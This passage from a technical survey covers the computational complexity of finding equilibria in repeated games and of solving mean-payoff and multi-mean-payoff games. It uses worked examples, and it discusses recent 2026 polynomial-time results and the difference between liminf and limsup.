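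If player 1 cannot secure more than 0 in the original game, stopping forever is an equilibrium with a total of 1. If player 1 can secure more than 0, then according to the proof player 1 stops in only a negligible share of rounds, so every equilibrium has a total of −1. Even a rough approximation of the best total would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

The second half of the argument is wrong. Take the zero-sum game with these payoffs for player 1:

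| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays top** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Player 1 plays bottom** | 1 | −1 |

Player 1 can secure 0.1 by always playing top, and player 2 can hold player 1 to 0.1 by always playing right. If the players spend 10 per cent of rounds in the cell that pays 1, and player 1 stops in the other 90 per cent, player 1 averages 0.1, player 2 averages −0.1, and player 3 averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Players 1 and 2 get exactly their punishment values, and player 3 gets more than the −1 that the others could impose, so the play is an equilibrium, with a total payoff of 0.8.

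More generally, if player 1 can secure v ≥ 0 and the best cell gives player 1 a payoff of m, the best total is 1 − 2v/m. This is below 1 exactly when v is positive, so computing it exactly is still hard. But v/m can be exponentially small, which makes the total almost the same as when v = 0, and an FPTAS would need exponential time to tell the two cases apart.

The bystander, player 3, causes another problem. Player 3 takes a turn after player 2, and the payoffs from player 2's move repeat in that round. Player 2's moves therefore count twice, which in Matching Pennies lowers what player 1 can secure from 0 to −1/3.

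The claim itself is true, though, and a modified construction proves it. Let a second bystander, who always gets 0, take a turn after player 2, and let player 3 move between players 1 and 2. Now all payoffs count twice and the balance is restored. Suppose also that each player has n actions in the original game and that its payoffs are multiples of 1/W. Its value is the average payoff over some cycle of at most 2n moves, so if the value is positive, it is at least τ = 1/(2nW). Finally, replace player 2's new action by one called "concede", with these payoffs for players 1, 2 and 3:

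| | Player 2 plays an old action | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays an old action** | u, −u, −1 | τ, 0, −1 |
| **Player 1 stops** | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Here u is player 1's payoff in the original game. Player 2 can guarantee 0 by always conceding, and can get no more than 0 if player 1 always stops.

If the original value is at most 0, player 1 cannot secure more than 0 either. Stopping forever is an equilibrium, and its total is 1.

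If the original value is positive, player 1 can secure τ, because the original strategy averages at least τ, each round of conceding gives τ, and after a concession player 1 can resume from whichever action gives the best continuation. In any equilibrium, the payoffs of players 1 and 2 must therefore sum to at least τ. They sum to that much only in cells where player 2 concedes and player 1 has not stopped, and they sum to 0 in all other cells. The players must therefore play the conceding cells in all but a negligible share of rounds, so the total is τ − 1.

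Estimating the best total to within 1/2 is then enough to determine whether the original value is positive, so no polynomial-time algorithm can produce such an estimate unless mean-payoff games are in P. This is consistent with the FPTAS for ε-equilibria. When ε is at least τ, which may be exponentially small, stopping forever is an ε-equilibrium whatever the original value is.

### When players move simultaneously

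With simultaneous moves, the difficulty depends on the number of players. Michael Littman and Peter Stone gave a polynomial-time algorithm for two players in 2005. With two players, the punishment value is the value of a one-shot zero-sum game, which a linear program can find. A two-player game is therefore easier to solve exactly if the players move simultaneously than if they take turns.

With three or more players it is the other way round. In an alternating-move game the punishers move one after another and see each other's moves, so they can behave like a single opponent. If everyone moves at once, the punishers have to randomise independently, and finding the best way to do so is hard. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2008) shows this with a game based on colouring a graph's nodes with three colours so that neighbours differ.

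Players 1 and 2 each name a node and a colour. Player 3 wins if their answers are inconsistent with a valid colouring, or if player 3 guesses the node that one of them has named. If a valid colouring exists, players 1 and 2 can limit player 3's chance of winning to 1/n, where n is the number of nodes. If none exists, player 3 can always win with probability at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Deciding whether a valid colouring exists is NP-complete, so approximating the punishment value closely enough to distinguish the two cases is NP-hard.

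Borgs and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium is hard even for methods that don't compute the punishment values. They add a "kibitzer" to a one-shot game. In each round the kibitzer names one player and an alternative action for that player, and collects from that player whatever they would have gained by taking it. Each original player can avoid an expected loss by playing a best reply, and the kibitzer can avoid one by copying a player's own choice, so everyone's payoff in equilibrium is 0. If the original players ever failed to play an equilibrium of the one-shot game, the kibitzer could profit. An equilibrium of the repeated game with the kibitzer therefore gives an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which is PPAD-hard to find even with two players.

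The result covers approximate equilibria and holds unless randomised algorithms can solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time. It assumes that the players discount future payoffs, which makes early rounds count. This matters because the simulation in the proof finds a near-equilibrium of the one-shot game within about 1/δ rounds, where 1 − δ is the discount factor.

Any finite number of early rounds has no effect on a long-run average, so the players could use those rounds to search for an equilibrium of the one-shot game by brute force and then play it forever. A short computer program can describe this strategy, so an approximate equilibrium is easy to write down if a program counts as an answer. This also works in alternating-move games, where the program would solve the mean-payoff games during play. Hardness results for long-run averages therefore have to require that the answer spell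 out the players' actions or payoffs.

| | Two players | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves, exact | Polynomial time (Littman and Stone) | At least as hard as the approximate problem |
| Simultaneous moves, approximate | Polynomial time | PPAD-hard under discounting (Borgs and colleagues) |
| Alternating moves, exact | As hard as mean-payoff games (Velner) | As hard as mean-payoff games (Velner) |
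| Alternating moves, approximate | FPTAS (Roth and colleagues) | FPTAS (Roth and colleagues) |
| Limsup payoffs, exact, either order of moves | One pass over the table | One pass over the table |

### Games with states

Alternating-move games are a special case of games in which the players' actions move the game between states. Ummels and Wojtczak study the general case with liminf payoffs and ask whether a game has an equilibrium in which each player's payoff lies between given bounds. This problem is NP-complete for pure strategies, so it is probably harder than its counterpart for alternating-move games.

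The reason is that a player's punishment value can differ from state to state. A player who could secure more than their current payoff from some state will deviate on reaching it, so finding an equilibrium involves choosing which states the play may pass through. One construction turns a logical formula into such a choice. A referee cycles through the formula's clauses forever and must pick a variable in each clause to treat as true or as false. Each variable is also a player. Treating a variable as true lowers that player's average, and treating it as false gives the player a chance to end the game with a payoff of 1 for themselves and 0 for the referee. If the referee treats the same variable as true at some times and false at others, that variable's player ends the game. The referee can keep the game going only by finding truth values that satisfy the whole formula.

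If the players may randomise, no algorithm can solve the problem in all cases, even when the players take turns. Randomising can help in these games because some moves are final. Suppose a referee must choose between two final states, each rewarding a different one of two other players, and both players can quit beforehand. Both may stay if the referee tosses a coin, but if the choice is certain, the player who expects nothing quits. In an alternating-move repeated game nothing is final, so the referee could alternate between the two outcomes instead of tossing a coin.

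*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) reports that, for pure strategies, the problem stays NP-complete even if all rewards are 0 or 1 and the only requirement is an upper bound on one player's payoff. Brice proves that the problem is also NP-complete for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which all threats are credible.

Some of these games have no subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies. In a classical example, two players alternate, and each can either end the game or pass. If the first player ends it, both get 1. If the second player ends it, both get 2. If they pass forever, the first player gets 0 and the second gets 3. After any history, the first player cannot plan to pass forever, because the second player would then do the same, and the first would get 0 when ending the game would give 1. So the first player must always plan to end the game at some later turn.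 But the second player would then end it just before that turn, to get 2 instead of 1. Knowing this, the first player would rather wait than end the game at any turn, which contradicts the plan to end it.

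## How hard mean-payoff games are

Finding the best equilibrium of an alternating-move game under liminf is as hard as solving mean-payoff games. Researchers looked for decades for a polynomial-time algorithm for these games, and one appeared in November 2026.

### A game on three vertices

In a mean-payoff game, each vertex belongs to one of the two players, who chooses which edge the token takes from it. In the following game, the maximiser, Max, owns a and c, and the minimiser, Min, owns b.

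| From | Owner | Edges and weights |
|---|---|---|
| a | Max | to a: 0; to b: 5 |
| b | Min | to a: −1; to c: −4 |
| c | Max | to a: 2; to b: 3 |

A positional strategy fixes one outgoing edge for each vertex the player owns. If both players use positional strategies, the token must return to some vertex, and from then on it repeats the same cycle forever. The long-run average is the average weight of that cycle. If the token starts at a, the results are:

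| Max's strategy | Min moves from b to a | Min moves from b to c |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at a | 0 | 0 |
| a to b, c to a | 2 | 1 |
| a to b, c to b | 2 | −1/2 |

Max can secure 1 by moving from a to b and from c to a, and Min can hold Max to 1 by moving from b to c. The value is therefore 1 from a, b and c. At c, Max would immediately get 3 instead of 2 by moving to b, but Min could then keep returning to c, and the average would be −1/2.

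### Why the current vertex is enough

The players may base their moves on the whole history, but Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem implies that this does not help either of them. One way to prove the theorem starts from discounting.

Suppose the weight of the move in round t counts β^(t−1) times, for some β below 1. The values v(i) of the discounted game then satisfy

v(i) = max over edges i → j of (r + βv(j)) if Max owns i,

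v(i) = min over edges i → j of (r + βv(j)) if Min owns i,

where r is the weight of the edge. These equations have exactly one solution. If we put two different lists of values into the right-hand side, the largest difference between the resulting lists is at most β times the original one, so two solutions cannot coexist.

If Max always takes an edge that attains the maximum, every move from i to j by either player satisfies r + βv(j) ≥ v(i). Chaining these inequalities along a play from i shows that Max's discounted total is at least v(i). By the same argument, Min can hold the total to at most v(i) by always taking an edge that attains the minimum. Both players therefore have optimal positional strategies for each β.

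The signs of finitely many rational functions of β determine whether a given pair of positional strategies is optimal. Each function changes sign only finitely often, so some pair is optimal for all β close enough to 1. In the example, the pair that gives 1 in the table is optimal for every β above about 0.12. Below that, Max prefers the immediate 3 at c. As β tends to 1, the discounted average of a play that ends in a cycle tends to the cycle's average, so a pair that is optimal for all β close to 1 is also optimal for the long-run average when both players use positional strategies.

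To extend this to all strategies, fix Max's strategy and let Min play in any way at all. Every cycle that Min can still reach has an average of at least the value v, since otherwise Min could reach a worse cycle with a positional strategy and repeat it. Any walk of T steps splits into such cycles and at most n − 1 leftover edges, where n is the number of vertices. If W is the largest weight in absolute value, Max's average after T rounds is at least

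v − 2(n − 1)W/T.

In the example, this is within 0.01 of the value after 2,000 rounds.

The bound holds for every T, so Max's strategy keeps the liminf at v or above. By the same argument, Min's strategy keeps the limsup at v or below. The two rules therefore give the same value when the players contest a single average. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, define the outcome by the limsup and note that using the liminf instead would make essentially no difference.

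The liminf and limsup of a single play can still differ. Suppose Max keeps to the best strategy, and Min alternates between moving to a and moving to c in longer and longer blocks. The running average can then swing between 1 and 2 forever, but Min gains nothing under either rule. The choice of rule therefore does not affect the punishment values.

### Short proofs and a slow algorithm

A positional strategy for Max that secures some threshold proves that the value is at least that high. To check the proof, a method of Richard Karp's finds the lowest cycle average that Min can reach against that strategy. Let d_k(i) be the least total weight of a walk with exactly k edges from the start to i. The lowest cycle average is

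the minimum over i of the maximum over k < n of (d_n(i) − d_k(i)) / (n − k),

leaving out vertices and lengths for which no such walk exists. In the example, with Max's best strategy and the start at a, we have d_0(a) = 0, d_2(a) = 4 and d_3(a) = 3, which gives 1 for vertex a. For b, d_1(b) = 5 and d_3(b) = 9, which gives 2. No walk of three edges ends at c, so the lowest average is 1.

In the same way, a strategy for Min proves that the value is below a threshold, so the problem is in NP ∩ coNP. Marcin Jurdziński showed that it is even in UP ∩ coUP, where each answer has exactly one valid proof. Such proofs are possible because the discounted equations have a single solution.

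Dorfman and Zwick show that computing optimal strategies for a mean-payoff game is as hard as solving the game from scratch, even if one already knows all its values. This matters for repeated games because players need the punishing strategy as well as the punishment value to carry out a threat.

Zwick and Paterson's pseudo-polynomial algorithm solves the game for one round, then two, then three, and so on. To find a vertex's total with k rounds left, it adds each outgoing edge's weight to the next vertex's total with k − 1 rounds left, then takes the sum that is best for the vertex's owner.

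| Rounds left | From a | From b | From c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 9 | 13 |
| 300 | 302 | 300 | 304 |

Every three rounds add 3 to each total, so the average per round tends to 1. In general, the total over k rounds differs from k times the value by at most 2nW. If the weights are whole numbers, the value is a fraction with denominator at most n, because it is the average of a cycle. Two different such fractions are at least 1/(n(n − 1)) apart. After 4n³W rounds the error in the average is at most 1/(2n²), so only one such fraction is close enough to the average to be the value. In the example, 540 rounds are enough.

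The factor W makes the algorithm slow when the weights are large. Suppose Max is on a loop of weight 0 and can take an edge of weight −W to a loop of weight 1. Max does better by staying in any game of up to W rounds, so the algorithm needs more than W rounds to find that the value is 1.

Later algorithms reduced the running time to roughly n × m × W steps for a graph with m edges, and randomized algorithms take about 2^√(n log n) steps regardless of W. In October 2026, Dorfman and Zwick still listed these two kinds as the fastest known and called the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm a major open question.

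### Noise and fixed points

Smoothed analysis explains why hard examples seldom turn up in practice. An adversary chooses the worst possible game, and random noise then slightly changes the weights. In 2024 Bruno Loff and Mateusz Skomra studied policy iteration, which repeatedly replaces a player's chosen edges with better ones. They scaled the weights to lie between −1 and 1 and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ. With high probability, their algorithm takes time polynomial in n and 1/ρ, provided the graph is ergodic, meaning that for any choice of weights, all vertices have the same value. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026) extends the result to all graphs.

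In the game with the entry fee, scaling turns the fee into 1 and the gain per round into 1/W. The difficulty depends on the two loops being nearly tied. Noise of size 0.01 typically makes one loop better by about 0.01 per round, so a few hundred rounds are enough to tell which is better.

The graphs of alternating-move games are ergodic because the other players can always return to their harshest actions. But the theorem assumes that independent noise is added to the weights, and one cell of a payoff table sets the weights of many moves, so the theorem does not directly cover small random changes to the table.

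Quasipolynomial algorithms for all mean-payoff games, with no assumption about noise, appeared in the autumn of 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of manuscripts that an unreleased OpenAI model produced, includes several on mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. One gives an algorithm for mean-payoff games that may also have random vertices, where chance picks the next edge. It takes 2^(O((log L)²)) steps for an input of length L.

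Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reached the same goal by a different method. The discounted equations have the form v = f(v), where f brings any two lists of values closer together. Applying f repeatedly converges to the solution, but the number of steps is proportional to 1/(1 − β), and the discount factor β may have to be exponentially close to 1 for the result to apply to the long-run average.

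Soleymani and Farina instead keep a cube that contains the solution. In each pass, for each coordinate, they move one of the cube's two faces inwards by an eighth of the side. About 1,725 passes shrink the side from 1 to 10^(−100). The slowest step is deciding which faces are safe to move, which takes quasipolynomial time. They pointed out that a polynomial-time method for finding such approximate fixed points would put mean-payoff games in P.

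### Mean-payoff games are in P

Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, proved that a game with k random vertices can be solved exactly in N^(O(2^k)) arithmetic operations, where N is the number of vertices and edges plus 2. An ordinary mean-payoff game has no random vertices (k = 0), so the bound is a fixed power of N. The numbers in the calculation also stay polynomially long, so mean-payoff games are in P. The algorithm finds optimal strategies as well as values.

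For ordinary mean-payoff games, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose β so close to 1 that any pair of strategies that is optimal at β stays optimal for every larger discount factor, and hence for the long-run average.
2. Start with any positional strategy for each player. For each vertex, compute the payoff that Max's strategy guarantees against Min's best reply, and the payoff to which Min's strategy limits Max. The value lies between the two.
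3. If the two payoffs are equal at every vertex, stop. Otherwise, solve an auxiliary fixed-point problem centred halfway between them, and use its solution to improve both strategies. This at least halves the largest gap. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose that in the example Max's initial strategy is to stay at a and move from c to b, and Min's is to move from b to a. Max's strategy guarantees a long-run average of 0 from a and −1/2 from b and c, and Min's strategy limits Max to 2 everywhere. The largest gap between these bounds is 2.5, and one improvement reduces it to about 1.25 or less.

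Halving alone does not limit the number of repetitions, because the gaps might be extremely small. Lu and colleagues show that every possible gap is a combination of the same numbers with small whole-number coefficients. The sizes of all such combinations fall into polynomially many ranges, and halving can take only polynomially many steps within each range, so the bound on repetitions does not depend on the size of the weights.

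The auxiliary problem is again to find a point x with f(x) = x, where f never moves two points further apart. The algorithm proposes a point x and checks whether each coordinate of f(x) is above or below that of x. This comparison reliably shows the direction of the correct value only for the coordinate furthest from its correct value, and the algorithm does not know which coordinate that is. If the furthest coordinate is too low by u, and f brings points slightly closer together, its new value is less than u from the correct one, so it must be higher than before.

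Lu and colleagues took a search method for this situation from OpenAI's work on linear programming. Linear programming already had polynomial-time algorithms, but, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the number of arithmetic operations they needed could grow with the number of digits in the data. A strongly polynomial algorithm, which avoids this, was published by OpenAI on 24 November 2026. Its search method keeps a large pool of guesses about which coordinates are furthest off and gives more weight to the guesses that the comparisons support.

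Only this method carries over to the games. Once the algorithm finds a point close enough to a solution, it solves an ordinary linear program with short numbers to get an exact solution.

The search finds approximate fixed points in polynomial time, which is what Soleymani and Farina had asked for. By the reductions they cite, stochastic mean-payoff games with any number of random vertices are in P. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among the month's results. The theorem about a fixed number of random vertices is stronger in one respect, because the number of operations it needs does not depend on the weights or the probabilities.

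The algorithm is far too slow to use. The number of queries in one search grows roughly as the 60th power of the number of vertices. With the constants in the proof, one search on a three-vertex graph makes more than 10^51 queries, while Zwick and Paterson's method solves the example in 540 short rounds. The older algorithms are still the practical choice for games with moderate payoffs.

### The best equilibrium under liminf

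Velner's method finds the best equilibrium of an alternating-move game under liminf by solving one mean-payoff game per player and then a linear program. It now runs in polynomial time for any number of players, so Roth and colleagues' conjecture that exact equilibria are easy to find is true. Velner's result that no FPTAS can approximate the best total assumed that mean-payoff games were not in P, so it no longer rules out an FPTAS.

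If the linear program is solved with OpenAI's new algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations in the whole liminf procedure depends only on the size of the payoff table, not on how many digits the payoffs have. This was already true of the limsup scan.

Both problems that Velner contrasts in alternating-move games are therefore now known to be in P. One was already trivial, and the other previously had no known polynomial-time algorithm. Only the liminf problem still requires computing the punishment values.

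## Keeping several averages up against an opponent

In alternating-move games, polynomial-time algorithms can now find the best equilibrium under either liminf or limsup. The choice between the two still affects the difficulty more when one player has to keep several averages up at once. For example, a computer system may have to limit both its average response time and its average power consumption, whatever its users do. In a repeated game, a group of players may want to guarantee each member a certain payoff, whatever the other players do.

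In a multi-mean-payoff game, two players, the controller and the opponent, move a token around a finite graph. Each edge has a list of k weights, one for each coordinate. The controller wins if the long-run average of every coordinate is at least 0, and otherwise the opponent wins. A threshold of 0 covers all cases because the weights can be rescaled and shifted. For example, doubling every weight and then subtracting 3 turns a threshold of 3/2 into 0.

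Velner and colleagues showed that deciding whether the controller can win from a given vertex is in NP ∩ coNP if every coordinate uses limsup. The problem is coNP-complete if every coordinate uses liminf, or if some use liminf and others limsup.

### One player, two loops

The rules differ even without an opponent. In an example from Velner and colleagues, the controller moves the token between two vertices, a and b. Each vertex has a loop, an edge back to itself. The loop at a is worth (2, 0), the loop at b is worth (0, 2), and the edges between a and b are worth (0, 0).

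Suppose that on its nth visit to either vertex the controller goes round the loop n times for every round already played. By the end of the visit, the loop accounts for at least n/(n + 1) of all rounds, so the average in its coordinate is at least 2n/(n + 1). Both coordinates therefore have a limsup of 2, the largest payoff on any edge. Their liminf is 0, because each average falls back towards 0 while the token is at the other vertex.

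Under liminf, the controller can get at most (1, 1) if it wants the same in both coordinates, because the two weights never sum to more than 2. To get (1, 1), it has to lengthen its visits more slowly. It goes once round each loop, then twice round each, then three times, and so on. After N such cycles it has played N² + 3N rounds, and each coordinate has a total of N(N + 1), so both averages are

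(N + 1) / (N + 3),

which tends to 1. Each average dips while the token is at the other vertex, but a single visit is a smaller and smaller share of the game, so the dips shrink to nothing.

A controller with finite memory can get as close as it likes to (1, 1) but cannot reach it, because its play ends in a cycle that repeats forever. If the cycle stays at one vertex, one of the averages is 0. If it visits both vertices, it crosses between them at least twice, with a payoff of (0, 0) each time, so the two averages sum to less than 2.

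| Visits to a and b | Liminf | Limsup |
|---|---|---|
| 99 loops each time | (0.99, 0.99) | (0.99, 0.99) |
| 1 loop at each, then 2 at each, then 3, … | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| On the nth visit, n times as long as the whole game so far | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

### Limsup goals can take turns

Under limsup payoffs, the controller can pursue one coordinate at a time. Velner and colleagues prove that if the controller can win each coordinate separately from every vertex, it can win all of them together.

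The controller follows its winning strategy for coordinate 1 until that average is above −α, for some small α > 0, then does the same for coordinate 2, and so on. After going through all the coordinates, it halves α and starts again. Each coordinate's strategy brings its average back above −α on every play, and the opponent has finitely many choices at each step. By König's lemma, which says that a tree with finite branching and no infinite branch is finite, there is a longest time that the opponent can delay this.

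The condition "from every vertex" is necessary, because pursuing one goal can move the token to a vertex from which another goal cannot be achieved. Suppose vertex a has a loop worth (−1, 1) and an edge to vertex x worth (0, 0), and the only edge from x is a loop worth (1, −1). From a, the controller can win coordinate 1 by moving to x or coordinate 2 by staying at a, but it cannot win both, because it cannot return from x.

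The algorithm for limsup deals with this by removing such traps:

1. For each coordinate, solve the ordinary mean-payoff game that uses only that coordinate's weights.
2. Remove every vertex from which the opponent wins that game.
3. Repeat on the remaining graph until no coordinate leads to a removal. The controller wins from all the vertices that remain.

In the example, solving coordinate 1 removes nothing. Solving coordinate 2 removes x, where that coordinate's payoff is −1 forever. This leaves a with only its loop, where the controller loses on coordinate 1, so the next pass removes a too. If x had an edge with payoff (0, 0) back to a, the algorithm would remove nothing, and the controller would win by alternating between the loops.

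The controller can always avoid a removed region. If the opponent could move into the region from some vertex, it would also win from that vertex, so the algorithm would have removed that vertex too. With k coordinates and n vertices, the algorithm solves about k × n ordinary mean-payoff games.

The algorithm also shows why the problem is in NP ∩ coNP. A list of the remaining vertices, with one positional strategy per coordinate, is enough to prove that the controller wins. A single positional strategy is enough to prove that the opponent wins. In each removed region, this strategy attacks the coordinate that led to the removal. The controller can escape only into a region that the algorithm removed earlier, so it can escape only finitely many times.

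### Liminf goals must hold at the same time

The controller can meet several limsup goals on different dates, because each has to hold only infinitely often, whereas liminf goals must all hold together from some date on.

| Rule for every coordinate | How the controller wins | How the opponent wins |
|---|---|---|
| Limsup | Each average returns close to 0 or higher infinitely often, on dates that may differ | From some date on, one particular average stays below a fixed negative level |
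| Liminf | From some date on, all the averages stay close to 0 or higher | Infinitely often, some average is below a fixed negative level, and it may be a different one each time |

Under limsup, the controller can switch between goals and the opponent has to settle on one coordinate, whereas under liminf the opponent can switch between coordinates and the controller has to keep all the averages up at once. *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with a single vertex and two loops, worth (1, −2) and (−2, 1). The controller can win either coordinate alone by repeating one loop, and can win both under limsup by alternating between the loops in longer and longer blocks. But the two weights sum to −1 in every round, so at least one average is always −1/2 or lower, and the controller loses under liminf.

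Without an opponent, the liminf problem is still easy. The controller needs a combination of cycles whose weights sum to at least 0 in every coordinate. Let x_e be the weight that the combination gives to edge e. The conditions are linear:

- at every vertex, the x_e of the incoming edges and of the outgoing edges have the same sum;
- for every coordinate i, the sum over all edges of x_e × w_i(e) is at least 0;
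- no x_e is negative, and together they sum to at least 1.

A linear program can check these conditions in each part of the graph where the token can travel from any vertex to any other. The cycles do not have to touch. In the two-loop example with thresholds (1, 1), subtracting 1 from each coordinate changes the loop weights to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which cancel out, and the weights of the edges between the loops to (−1, −1). The controller makes the average loss from crossing negligible by crossing less and less often. A controller with finite memory needs one connected cycle that includes the crossings, and every such cycle has a negative total in at least one coordinate.

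Adding an opponent makes the problem hard, even though the opponent never needs memory. Varying its choice at a vertex does not help it. Suppose the controller has one strategy that wins if the opponent always goes left there, and another that wins if it always goes right. If the opponent varies its choice, the controller can treat the play as two separate games and, after each choice, continue the game that matches it. In each game, the total eventually stays above −ε times the number of rounds in that game, so the combined total stays above about −ε times the number of all rounds.

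If the opponent can win, a positional strategy is therefore a short proof of it. Linear programs can check this proof, so the problem is in coNP. Nobody knows of a short proof that works whenever the controller can win. The obvious method is to test every positional strategy of the opponent. If the opponent has 50 vertices with two edges each, there are 2^50 such strategies, about 10^15.

### Turning a formula into a game

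Velner and colleagues show that the liminf problem is as hard as any problem in coNP by translating 3SAT formulas into games. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of truth values makes at least one literal in every clause true. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, so deciding whether it is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete.

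In the game, the controller picks a clause and the opponent answers with a literal from that clause. The token then returns to the start, so each exchange takes three rounds. Each literal has its own coordinate. An answer of x adds 1 to the coordinate for x and subtracts 1 from the coordinate for not-x. All other weights are 0.

Clauses of two literals are enough to show how this works. Take the formula

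(x or y) and (not-x or y) and (x or not-y).

Let X be the number of times the opponent has answered x minus the number of times it has answered not-x, and define Y in the same way for y. The four coordinates have totals X, −X, Y and −Y.

| The controller picks | The opponent chooses between |
|---|---|
| x or y | X rises by 1; Y rises by 1 |
| not-x or y | X falls by 1; Y rises by 1 |
| x or not-y | X rises by 1; Y falls by 1 |

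The formula is true if x and y are both true, so the opponent can always answer x or y and never a negation. After T rounds, X + Y is about T/3, so the averages of the coordinates −X and −Y sum to about −1/3. At every late date, at least one of these averages is about −1/6 or lower, so the opponent wins under liminf.

Adding the clause (not-x or not-y) makes the formula unsatisfiable. Every combination of signs now has its own clause, so the controller can keep X and Y close to 0. It picks the clause that contains not-x if X is positive and x otherwise, and it chooses between not-y and y in the same way. If X and Y are both 1, for example, it picks (not-x or not-y), and either answer brings one of them back to 0. X and Y stay between 0 and 1, so all four averages tend to 0 and the controller wins.

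The general proof considers only positional strategies for the opponent, because the opponent does not need memory. Such a strategy gives a fixed answer to each clause. If the formula is unsatisfiable, two of these answers must conflict, with x for one clause and not-x for another. The controller alternates between those two clauses, and the weights cancel. The opponent therefore has no winning strategy, so the controller must have one.

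Deciding the winner on the same graph is much easier under limsup. It takes one pass through the clauses, whereas under liminf it means deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. To win under limsup, the opponent has to push one particular average down for good, and it can do this only if some literal appears in every clause. No literal does so in the satisfiable formula above. If the opponent keeps answering x or y, the controller can pick (not-x or y) for a long time, then (x or not-y) for much longer, and so on. The average of −X returns close to 0 at the end of each block of y answers, and the average of −Y returns close to 0 at the end of each block of x answers.

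A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a game with 601 vertices and 200 coordinates, and all its weights are −1, 0 or 1. The problem is therefore hard even when the weights are small, unlike ordinary mean-payoff games, which Zwick and Paterson's method solves quickly in that case.

### A single limsup goal does not help

Mixing limsup and liminf coordinates does not make the problem easier than using liminf alone. Velner and colleagues show that if exactly one coordinate uses limsup and the rest use liminf, changing that one to liminf never changes the winner.

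Suppose the opponent has a positional winning strategy when every coordinate uses liminf. Then, for some constant c > 0, that strategy keeps at least one average at about −c or lower at every late date. Now suppose one coordinate uses limsup instead. If its average rises above −c/2 infinitely often, some other coordinate's average must be near −c or lower at each of those late dates. At least one of the other coordinates is therefore that low infinitely often and misses its liminf goal. In the game with loops worth (1, −2) and (−2, 1), the controller wins if both coordinates use limsup but loses if either uses liminf.

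If several coordinates use limsup, the controller can raise their averages one at a time, but it has to keep all the liminf averages up throughout. The algorithm is the same as for limsup alone, except that at each step it solves a game with all the liminf coordinates and one of the limsup ones. Since solving those games can already be coNP-hard, the mixed problem is coNP-complete.

### Controllers with limited memory

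If the controller has finite memory, the same player wins under liminf and limsup, and deciding who wins is coNP-complete under both. Limsup is easier only if the controller has unlimited memory.

Velner and colleagues prove the finite-memory result using multi-energy games. In these games, each coordinate is a store, such as a battery, and the controller wins if it can keep every store from falling below 0 from some finite starting charge. A finite-memory controller can win the game of averages exactly when it can win the energy game.

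The proof of one direction tracks the token's vertex together with the state of the controller's memory. If the token could go round a cycle of these pairs with a negative total in some coordinate, the opponent could repeat that cycle forever and win. A winning controller therefore allows no such cycle, and the stores can fall by only a limited amount before some cycle closes.

For the other direction, suppose a controller wins the energy game, perhaps with unlimited memory. By Dickson's lemma, a standard fact about lists of non-negative whole numbers, the token in every infinite play must at some point return to a vertex with every store at least as full as on an earlier visit. The controller can then act as if it were back at the earlier visit, so it needs to plan for only finitely many histories.

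If the controller may use only positional strategies, the problem is NP-complete, even with two coordinates and no opponent. The proof reduces from the NP-complete problem of finding, in a graph with n vertices, a path from w to x and a path from y to z that share no vertex. Add an edge from x to y with weights (n, −1) and one from z to w with weights (−1, n), and give every other edge weights (−1, −1). A positional controller that starts at w ends up repeating a simple cycle. To keep both totals at 0 or above, the cycle must contain both new edges, and its remaining edges then form the two paths.

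*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) gives the same classification for a coalition of agents that must enforce several averages. The problem is NP-complete without memory and coNP-complete with finite or unlimited memory. The paper also covers a language that combines these guarantees with statements about the order of events, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". With finite-memory strategies, checking a statement in this language is complete for doubly exponential time (2 to the power of an exponential).

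### The gap is now polynomial against coNP-complete

The 2012 algorithm for limsup showed only that the problem was no harder than ordinary mean-payoff games, up to a polynomial factor. Lu and colleagues have since put those games in P, so the limsup problem is in P too. They define payoffs by liminf, but the choice between liminf and limsup makes no difference for a single coordinate. The number of arithmetic operations in their algorithm does not depend on the size of the weights, so the same is true of the whole limsup procedure.

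| Controller's memory | Limsup in every coordinate | Liminf in some or all coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Finite | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| None | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The new algorithm for mean-payoff games therefore widens the gap here, although it narrowed the one for best equilibria.

The gap between the two problems also rests on a weaker assumption than before. When the limsup problem was known only to be in NP ∩ coNP, the two problems would have been in the same class if NP = coNP. Now they are in the same class only if P = NP. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, listed P versus NP among the problems that AI had not solved by early November, and expected it to need techniques that AI won't find on its own.

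However, the liminf problem does not necessarily take exponential time. The usual argument that it does would combine the reduction from 3SAT with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now known to be false. Fortnow expects that the algorithm that refuted the hypothesis will never beat existing SAT solvers in practice.

In practice, one would solve the limsup problem with the older mean-payoff algorithms. These take about k × n² × m × W steps in total for k coordinates and a graph with n vertices, m edges and weights up to W. For three coordinates, 100 vertices, 500 edges and weights up to 10, that is 150 million steps, or a few seconds at most on a computer.

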